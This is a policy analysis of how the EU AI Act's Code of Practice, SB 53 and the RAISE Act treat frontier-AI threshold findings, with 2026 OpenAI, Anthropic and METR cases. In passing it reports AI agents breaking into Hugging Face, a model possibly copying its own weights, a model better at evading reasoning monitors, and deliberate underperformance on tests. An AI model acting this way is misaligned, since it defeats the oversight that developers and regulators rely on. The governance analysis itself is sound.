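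Suppose the company's European framework has two cyber tiers. Its older products have already reached the lower tier, which covers useful help to human hackers. The upper tier, like the company's threshold under the state laws, is the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network with no human help. Measure 1.1 requires the framework to outline the safeguards the company would need at each tier, and the company must justify how its use of the tiers keeps risk acceptable. The company still chooses where to set the tiers, so two signatories with equally capable models could reach different findings, as they could in California. But the AI Office can compare their unredacted frameworks and ask why the findings differ.

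Measure 1.1 also requires the company to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it must explain its assumptions. In October 2026, for example, the company might have forecast a 70% chance of passing its lower cyber tier by the end of 2027. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require nothing similar. A forecast gives the AI Office advance warning of a capability, and a reason to ask questions if the predicted date passes without a reported finding. But a company that wants to avoid those questions can give a very wide range of dates.

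### From a test result to a full assessment

Measure 1.2 of the Code requires a signatory to run quick, often automated tests throughout a model's development. The signatory chooses the trigger points for these tests and justifies them in its framework, such as each time it has used a certain amount of computing power, or before it gives more employees access to the model. If the February test was one of these tests, the Code requires the company to respond to the result by testing more widely or deeply, or by starting a full risk assessment.

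Measure 1.2 does not specify which results require a full assessment. The company could respond in February with just a few more hacking tests, but it must complete a full assessment before the June release. In that assessment, it must identify the systemic risks, analyse them and determine whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the company must add safeguards and assess the risks again.

The full assessment must meet much more demanding standards than the quick tests. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, along with open-ended testing to find unexpected abilities. The Code also requires testers to draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the people likely to misuse it could. If criminals would give the model hacking software and let it work for several days, a one-hour test with no tools is not good enough. Testers must also reduce the chance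 that the model deliberately performs badly. They need enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched early and properly and found nobody suitable. If the company found nobody suitable, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The state laws do not require outside testing.

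The company must then estimate the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4). The February test did not show how many criminals would get access to the model, how often their attacks would succeed or what those attacks would cost. But the Code accepts a rough estimate, such as a rating of "moderate" or "critical".

### Deciding whether to go ahead

A model that reaches the upper cyber tier may still pose an acceptable risk. Under Measure 4.1, the company judges this by applying the criteria in its framework, with a safety margin in case testers have missed some of the model's abilities, users find a way around the safeguards, or the assessment is wrong in some other way. The company might, for example, accept the risk of giving access only to vetted security firms but not the risk of letting anyone open an account.

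Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the signatory can foresee that they soon will not be, then before continuing it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again.

This rule covers the engineers who were already using the model to write code in February, because the Code's definition of use includes the signatory's own use. The company therefore cannot wait until June to decide whether they may continue. It should decide soon after the finding, although the Code sets no deadline and does not expressly require the engineers to stop in the meantime.

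The American rule closest to Measure 4.2 is the release ban that New York dropped in 2026. Unlike that ban, Measure 4.2 lets the company apply criteria it wrote itself, and no official has to approve the result. But the company must explain its decision to a regulator, and the Commission can now require a developer to add safeguards or take a model off the market. Neither state's law gives its officials that power after a finding.

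### Safeguards against misuse and theft

Commitment 5 covers safeguards against a model doing harm or helping others to do it. These safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). Samwald and colleagues give examples that include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving vetted users access first. The company can choose other methods, but they must suit the way it plans to release the model. For example, a filter that runs on the company's servers would do little if people could download the model's weights.

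Commitment 6, which deals with theft, is more specific. The company must state which attackers it intends to keep out, including insiders and an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code counts an AI model as a possible insider, which matters here because this model can break into networks and might try to copy its own weights out of the company.

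The required protections include a register of every device that holds the weights, strong encryption, and access controls that the company checks at least every six months. The company may replace a listed protection with another that serves the same purpose. SB 53 does not list protections or specify which attackers to guard against.

Besides the attackers the Code expressly covers, the company must plan for any others it should expect, given what the model can do. The Code does not expressly require protection against government intelligence services, which have far more than €1 million to spend, but after the February finding the company would find it hard to argue that no government would want to steal this model.

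### The Model Report

The Code sets no deadline for telling the AI Office about the February finding. The company must send its main report, called the Model Report, by the time it places the model on the market, so the AI Office may receive it on the day of the release, too late to raise concerns beforehand. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it promptly sends an interim version explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

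The AI Office could learn of the finding earlier, though less directly, from an updated framework. Once a model has passed the lower cyber tier, the company's forecast of when that would happen is out of date. If the model has also reached the framework's highest tier, the company must write a higher one, perhaps for attacks on the networks that run a power grid. Measure 1.3 requires signatories to keep this information current, and the AI Office receives each new version of the framework within five business days of its approval. An official could work out what had happened by comparing the October and spring versions. But the company decides when an update is appropriate, so this is less reliable than a duty to report each finding.

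The Model Report must contain far more than the public summary SB 53 requires. Samwald and colleagues call for a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that justification would fail. The company must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how the testers drew out the model's abilities. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These samples could show that a low score came from a software fault or the model's refusal to take part rather than a lack of ability. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

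A company must also update the Model Report when it has reason to believe that the justification in it no longer holds. Suppose that in September 2027 researchers find a better way to draw out hacking ability, and the company learns that another model it already sells passed the upper tier long ago. SB 53 requires no transparency report in that situation, but the Code requires the company to repeat the full assessment, update the Model Report within a reasonable time and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. The Code also requires updates at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

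| Date | Event | What the Code or the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| **1 September 2026** | The company calculates that training will pass 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission by 15 September |
| **13 October 2026** | Last day to approve the framework, if the company notified on 15 September | Give the AI Office an unredacted copy by 20 October |
| **10 February 2027** | The model reaches the upper cyber tier | Test further or begin a full assessment; decide whether internal use can continue |
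| **15 June 2027** | Release in the EU | Full assessment complete; Model Report due, or an interim report with the full one by 6 July |
| **15 December 2027** | Six months after the report, if the company sent it on 15 June | Updated Model Report, unless an exception applies |

The public may learn less under the Code than under SB 53. A signatory must publish summaries of its framework and Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. SB 53's publication duties have no such condition.

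A threshold finding is not a serious incident under the Code or a critical safety incident in the two states. But the Code covers more of the events that might follow a finding than the state laws do. If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, the signatory must report it within five days of learning of that involvement, even if nobody was hurt. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face appears to be such a breach.

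### Does the Act cover a model before its release?

OpenAI's technical report found that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). The AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents of this kind, and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some lawyers say the Act does not cover such models, because it exempts research.

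Their best textual support is Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On this reading, the Act did not cover the imagined company's February test or anything that went wrong during it.

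The European Commission takes a broader view in its guidelines, which treat a model's life as beginning with the main training run and say developers must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously from then on. The Commission bases this on a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act) that refers to measures along the model's entire lifecycle. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

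The disagreement makes less difference if the company releases its model. By June, the imagined company must have completed a full assessment, and its Model Report must include the February result if that result is relevant to the risk. The exemption matters much more if a model does damage during testing or the company never releases it.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act can cover models that a company keeps for its own use. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The argument distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model combined with the software and tools that make it useful. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, when a developer builds its own model into such a system, the model counts as placed on the market. If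 a company's engineers use its model through a coding tool, the company may therefore have placed the model on the market without selling it. Article 2(8) would then no longer help the company, because Pistillo reads it as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external.

The main objection is that the Act applies to general-purpose models when a provider places them "on the market", and most people would not describe a company's private use of its own model that way. Pistillo answers that excluding such models would oddly leave the Act covering a company's weaker internal systems but not its most capable ones. The objection still has some force, because Recital 97 excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines take the same position, according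 to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Act would probably cover a model that writes the code for a product sold in Europe, but probably not one that only summarises staff meetings.

A separate exemption, Article 2(6), covers models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". It could be important because AI companies increasingly use their models to do AI research. Pistillo considers the exemption narrow, since the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. He draws the boundary by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction based on scale and purpose. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. On this reading, a small model trained to show how deception arises would be exempt, but a model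 used to make the company's next product cheaper to train would not.

Pistillo acknowledges weaknesses in the analogy. Some scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and a scientific result may later become part of a product. Scientific research also has a broader meaning under EU data protection law, which includes privately funded work. But even a broad reading would not easily cover the imagined company's model, because the engineers use it for ordinary coding and the company intends to sell it.

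If the company cancelled the June release, its strongest argument that the Act does not cover the model might be that its engineers are in San Francisco and New York, so their use of it is not "own use in the Union". The Act also applies where people in the EU use a system's output, and the AI Office could argue that this includes code the model wrote for a product sold there. The AI Office's case would be stronger if the company opened an office in Dublin and let the engineers there use the model. If the Act did not apply, the company would still have promised under Measure 4.2 to use the model only while the risk was acceptable, but it would have no duty under Article 55 for the Commission to enforce.

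## What followed when developers declared that a model had reached a threshold?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same decision as the imagined company. In February, OpenAI rated a model High for cyber capability for the first time, and later in the year it rated two models Critical. In November, Anthropic declared that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Of the three bodies of law, only SB 53 was enforceable throughout the year.

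### OpenAI's first High rating for cyber capability

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, on 5 February 2026. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice.

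OpenAI had concluded that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was very capable at cybersecurity but did not reach High. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the new model as High as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 the year before. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). His statement differs from the system card on whether OpenAI had found that the model reached the threshold.

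Irregular, an outside company that tests models on offensive security, found in its *Model Evaluation* that GPT-5.3-Codex did well on narrow tasks such as identifying badly configured systems and explaining vulnerabilities. But the model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a harder benchmark, and was weak at long-term planning and adapting to a scenario. These results fit the part of the High definition about finding and exploiting flaws better than the part about automating complete attacks. Irregular described the High rating as a conservative choice that early-warning tests can trigger.

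OpenAI responded to the rating with new safeguards. It trained the model to behave safely, monitored its use automatically, limited advanced capabilities to trusted users and used threat intelligence to enforce its rules. It also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.3-Codex with Major Agentic Gains* (2026), an article on the AI-written news site Machine Herald, reported that OpenAI delayed API access because of the rating. Other companies use the API to build the model into their own products, so the delay would have held back part of the release. OpenAI later applied High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and described them in that model's system card.

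Within a week of the release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53, which makes the company's framework binding. Fortune (2026) reported that, for models with high cyber risk, the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment, such as the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

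OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, which states that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

The dispute is about whether the framework contained that condition before OpenAI explained it. The admission of ambiguity helps OpenAI, since a court may hesitate to penalise a company for breaking an unclear promise, but OpenAI weakened its position by publishing the narrower reading alongside the model that benefited from it. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days if the change is material. OpenAI had no such duty if it was only interpreting the existing text.

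Long-range autonomy is also hard for outsiders to check because the April 2025 framework lists it as a subject for further research and sets no High or Critical threshold for it. OpenAI's system card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on long-running tasks involving research and tool use, which gives the Midas Project an argument, but Irregular's finding that the model was weak at long-term planning supports OpenAI.

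The Midas Project cannot bring the case itself, because only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the Los Angeles Times reported that the suit concerned the July break-in at Hugging Face. The courts therefore have not settled what the framework required in February. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026), so a developer that wrongly claims it followed its framework may face a second allegation.

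In July, after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented these same safeguards, its protections against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. Before the break-in, the question had been only about wording.

OpenAI exposed itself to the February allegation by cautiously treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High. If it had concluded that the model was below High, as it had for GPT-5.2-Codex, the framework would not have required the disputed safeguards because of cyber capability. The Midas Project would then have had to challenge the test results, which is much harder for an outsider than comparing a rating with a published promise.

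### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast its models are improving. If AI does much of the work of building the next AI, capabilities could advance faster than people can assess them or prepare safeguards. The policy refers to "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) breaks the definition in the July 2026 version into two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the speedup plausibly comes from AI automating research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

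The words "or expect" make this an early warning. Anthropic can meet the threshold before progress has actually doubled.

Anthropic had been reporting on this risk since February. METR (2026), the independent evaluator, reviewed the February risk report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that had too few participants and whose questions were not detailed enough. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such surveys poorly. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

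Anthropic then revised the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses the change, and Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that more detailed definitions had replaced simpler ones. The new wording gave outsiders a number to check, but Anthropic had rewritten the threshold shortly before reporting its own result.

In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it also disclosed that Claude wrote a large majority of the code that went into its products and internal systems. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. According to a cybersecurity blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because its models had become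 too good for its best task-based tests to measure further improvement.

Anthropic expressed less certainty in a confidential version of its report than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's comparison of the two. In the confidential version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the report's data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

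The measurement is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary of the central estimate, but it left out how close Anthropic thought it was. It also addressed only half of the policy's test. A company already near a doubling, whose models keep getting better at research, might reasonably expect to pass that point.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's models may therefore have crossed it almost four months before Anthropic said so.

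### How METR tested the claim

METR published a second document that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the more recent evidence. Anthropic shared internal data from 12 August to 29 October for the assessment, including training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview its researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could decline requests and redact confidential information, but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

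Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times the earlier one or as high as 3 times. Its main public evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks, which Brinsa reports rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

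METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but subjectively estimated that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the answer.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees gave a much larger figure for their personal speed, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that one should expect a large personal speedup if overall progress has doubled. AI improves through both better methods and more computing power. If each had previously contributed half the growth and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

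Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple economic model Cotra uses, labour and experimental computing power matter equally, and the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. A company would therefore need the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour to find better methods two to three times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research speeds up. The poll is therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but it is weak evidence that progress had doubled, and METR treated it that way.

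Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The evidence supports that conclusion but does not settle it, because METR did not measure exactly what the policy describes. METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to overall capabilities. METR also compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. The policy's condition about AI's role is easier to meet because it requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

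Readers cannot resolve these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs speed up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and urged Congress to subpoena the full report.

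### A declaration in a securities filing

Anthropic made its declaration in documents for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. It had filed an S-1, the registration statement that American companies must give the Securities and Exchange Commission before such a sale. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that an amendment on 2 November added a warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* that Anthropic told TechCrunch its current models had not crossed the threshold.

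METR published its two documents three days later. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing again and announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The declaration was consistent with Anthropic's statement to TechCrunch, because the policy counts expected progress. On this basis, Anthropic could also accept that the threshold applied without accepting METR's suggestion that it might have applied since July.

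Anthropic had warned investors before METR published, so METR's publication may not have prompted the declaration. However, METR had been working inside the company since August, and its questions may have influenced the first warning. The order of events is not enough to establish how much difference METR made.

Meeting the threshold had limited consequences under the policy. Anthropic lists its thresholds and the mitigations each would call for in a table that is part of its recommendations for the whole industry. Earlier versions had made stronger promises about what Anthropic would do alone. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the company was no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if a competitor released one first. GovAI was more sympathetic, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep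 commitments it will not follow.

SB 53 may have added little. The research threshold has legal force in California only if Anthropic's separate compliance framework includes it. The threshold also measures a company's rate of progress, while SB 53 concerns whether a particular model has dangerous capabilities. Faster research is not one of the law's catastrophic risks, but an assessment of it would probably count as a catastrophic risk assessment if it covered whether a model might escape its developer's control. Anthropic would then have to include it in its confidential summary to the state.

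Securities law gave Anthropic a stronger reason to speak publicly, since a company can be liable for misleading investors. After the announcement, Anthropic still planned to offer 825 million shares, including some from existing shareholders, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November. The estimated price was $70 to $78 per share, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total.

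### OpenAI's Critical ratings

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is much higher than its High threshold. Under the April 2025 framework, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

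The framework's consequences for a Critical model are also more severe. OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would be good enough for such a model, and it promised to halt further development of one until it had. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework and said that its unfinished Astra model might be Critical. It was therefore changing the rules for dangerous models while still deciding whether Astra was one. It may have had good reasons, since the Hugging Face break-in had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's precautions.

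OpenAI later rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, but still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published evidence for the ratings on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, doing original security research along the way. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model rated High, had never succeeded. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168.

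This is strong evidence for the part of the definition about attacking well-defended targets, and the institute concluded that it supported OpenAI's ratings. It is less direct evidence about finding flaws in many real critical systems, because the test used one simulated network. The models also faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

The institute tested the models with their safeguards off, which is the right way to measure what they can do. The results therefore do not show how well OpenAI's safeguards would stop a criminal from using the released version. Monitoring GPT-6.2 Astra's written reasoning, a safeguard against the model itself, may have become less reliable. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that it was better at evading such monitors in some tests, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November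 2026).

SB 53 required OpenAI to keep whatever commitments it had made about Critical models in its framework. OpenAI also had to publish a summary of its risk assessments under that law and provide a Model Report under the EU Code, but it did not need a regulator's approval for the rating or the release.

### Delay, safeguards and legal exposure

| | GPT-5.3-Codex | Anthropic's research threshold | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
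|---|---|---|---|
| **What the developer declared** | High, as a precaution | Threshold met, on expected progress | Critical |
| **Effect on release** | Delayed API access, according to Machine Herald | No effect on the planned share sale; the threshold concerned no particular release | Did not prevent the release of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| **Safeguards** | Monitoring, trusted access and enforcement against misuse | The policy calls for heightened mitigations | The framework promises safeguards during development and before release |
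| **Legal exposure** | Alleged breach of SB 53 | Possible liability to investors for misleading statements | Duty to keep the framework's promises for Critical models |

The High rating had the clearest practical effect, because OpenAI had chosen and prepared the safeguards for it in advance. It also led to the clearest legal allegation, because the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with a specific promise about High models. Anthropic's policy was more flexible, so critics had less to enforce. A developer that wants to reduce its legal risk therefore has a reason to write vaguer promises, even if it reports every finding honestly.

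In each case, the developer also revised or reinterpreted its rules around the time it approached the threshold. OpenAI clarified the High safeguards in February and began rewriting its framework in August, and Anthropic redefined its research threshold in July. Some revision is inevitable, because companies write thresholds before they know what their models or tests will look like. But the legal duties depend on the wording, so a company can sometimes change what it must do after a finding by revising the document instead of disputing the evidence.

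### Findings that were never declared

All three cases are known because a company chose to announce something, so they cannot show how often developers suppress findings. The public would see three declarations in a year whether developers had made three threshold findings and declared them all or made 30 and hidden 27.

The declared cases may also be unusual. A company has less reason to hide a finding when its safeguards are ready or when outsiders are likely to discover the capability anyway. It would be most tempted to hide findings that would force a long delay or an expensive change of plan. Even if declaring a threshold was relatively undisruptive for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, declaring other findings might have been much more disruptive.

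In a rare case, METR was able to compare Anthropic's public statement with the confidential version. The two differed in emphasis, and the comparison revealed no definite finding that Anthropic had hidden. But Anthropic had agreed to give METR access, and a company with more to hide would be less likely to agree.

Developers' published conclusions that a model falls below a threshold are a better place to look for missing findings of dangerous capability. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach its High threshold would read the same whether the testing was excellent, careless or deliberately weak. To estimate how often such conclusions are wrong, independent evaluators would need to retest a sample of these models. They would also need evidence of what each developer knew at the time to distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate ones.

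## Do duties that follow a finding weaken the incentive to test?

Most of the duties in all three bodies of law apply only after a developer finds a dangerous capability, so a developer can save money by not looking very hard. Economists have studied this choice since the 1980s, mostly in manufacturers and polluters. Several of their models predict that companies will look less for bad news if they have to disclose it or pay for it. One remedy that follows from the models is a separate duty to test, which the EU has adopted more fully than California or New York.

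### Sellers who must reveal what they learn

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) studies a seller who does not know how good its product is but can find out with a free and accurate test. The seller tests and reveals the result if disclosure is voluntary, but does not test if the law makes disclosure mandatory.

A simple case from *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) helps explain this odd result. An asset is worth either 0 or 1, with equal chances, and buyers pay what they expect it to be worth. Suppose disclosure is voluntary and buyers believe the seller has not tested, so they offer 0.5. The seller can test in secret, collect 1 after a good result, and keep quiet and collect 0.5 after a bad one, for an average of 0.75. Because buyers can work this out, they come to treat silence as a sign of a bad result and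 offer a silent seller nothing, so the seller has to test.

Now suppose the law forces the seller to reveal any result it has. If buyers trust the seller to obey, they will conclude from its silence that it has not tested, rather than that it is hiding a bad result, and will offer 0.5. Testing would bring the seller 1 half the time and 0 the other half, which also averages 0.5, so it has no reason to test.

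In practice, tests cost money. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assumed that each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to do, and that this cost differs between firms. In their model, customers cannot see whether a firm has paid, but a firm that has paid can prove what it learned. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm with bad news can therefore stay silent, because customers cannot tell it apart from the firms that are silent because they never paid to learn.

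Polinsky and Shavell found that knowing a product's risk is worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary. The firm can publish good results and withhold bad ones, and if it doesn't test, it sells less because customers suspect it of hiding something. A disclosure duty removes both reasons to test, so fewer firms do. Some still test because knowing the risk helps them set prices, but a firm usually gains less from that knowledge than society does. In the version of the model where demand falls in a straight line as price rises, the firm gains exactly half as much.

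Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be the better rule. Mandatory disclosure gives customers everything that firms know, but firms learn more under voluntary disclosure, which lets them withhold some of what they find. The choice doesn't matter if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, because customers who expect full compensation no longer care about the risk. Such liability helps little with a catastrophe, which could do more damage than any developer could pay for.

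Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, used an earlier model that was more favorable to mandatory disclosure. He found that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable, because sellers who can keep quiet spend too much on investigation. But Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, showed that the case for mandatory disclosure weakens when sellers know more than buyers before they investigate. AI developers usually do, since they have seen how their earlier models performed and can run quick checks during training.

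All these models rely on customers to punish a seller for bad news or suspicious silence. That works for a drug with side effects, where the customer is the person at risk. Someone who buys access to an AI model that can break into corporate networks is unlikely to be the victim, and might pay more for it. For an AI developer, much of the burden of a threshold finding comes from the safeguards, delays and legal exposure that follow it.

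### Audits that help the regulator

Polluters are more like AI developers, because most of the harm they do falls on outsiders and a regulator imposes the penalty. In the early 1990s the Coors Brewing Company paid for an environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. The state would never have known about the violations without the company's own investigation, according to *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000).

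Pfaff and Sanchirico modeled this kind of case. A firm does not know how much harm it is causing and cannot fix a problem until it has paid to investigate. Investigating leaves documents and potential whistleblowers, which make the regulator more likely to find out about the problem. They showed that firms then investigate too little under ordinary fines, even if the regulator sets the fines correctly for firms that have investigated.

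Suppose a factory is doing $10 million of harm, and the regulator has a 30% chance of detecting it if the factory has investigated and a 15% chance if it hasn't. With a fine of about $33 million, the expected penalty is $10 million for a factory that has investigated, which equals the harm, but only $5 million for one that hasn't. If the repair costs $6 million, finding and fixing the problem would save society $4 million. But the factory is better off not investigating, because it would spend $6 million plus the cost of the investigation to avoid an expected fine of $5 million. The incentive to investigate is even weaker when the problem is too expensive to fix, because then an investigation only raises the chance of a fine.

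*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that, without rules requiring documentation and outside scrutiny of it, AI developers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger, because companies have sometimes lost lawsuits after discussing risks in documents that a court could obtain. It cites a guide that advises companies on writing documents to minimise litigation risk. It proposes requiring developers to produce the records anyway, so that a company can no longer protect itself by having none.

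Pfaff and Sanchirico's preferred remedy is a higher fine for firms that did not investigate. A firm that investigated would pay the lower fine even if it neither fixed nor reported what it found. The difference between the fines would cancel out the extra risk of being caught that comes from investigating, so the firm would have no reason to prefer ignorance.

A regulator often can't tell which firms have investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest basing penalties on three indirect signs. The regulator could lower the penalty when it learned of the violation from the firm's own internal documents, since a firm that never looked would have few of them. It could also lower the penalty when the firm reported the violation itself. Or it could punish ignorance by adding a penalty for any harm the firm would have fixed had it known. An AI developer might face this added penalty if outsiders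 discovered a dangerous capability in its released model that it would have guarded against had it run the obvious test.

### Lower penalties for owning up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked how a government can persuade people to report their own harmful acts. In their basic model, a person who stays silent faces some chance of an inspection and a fine. A person who reports the act pays a fixed amount and avoids the inspection. People will report if this amount is at most the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. For example, if the fine is $100,000 and inspectors catch one offender in four, people will report if doing so costs them $25,000 or less.

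A charge at that level leaves the expected cost of the harmful act unchanged, so the scheme deters as many people as before. The government also saves money because it needs to inspect only those who did not report.

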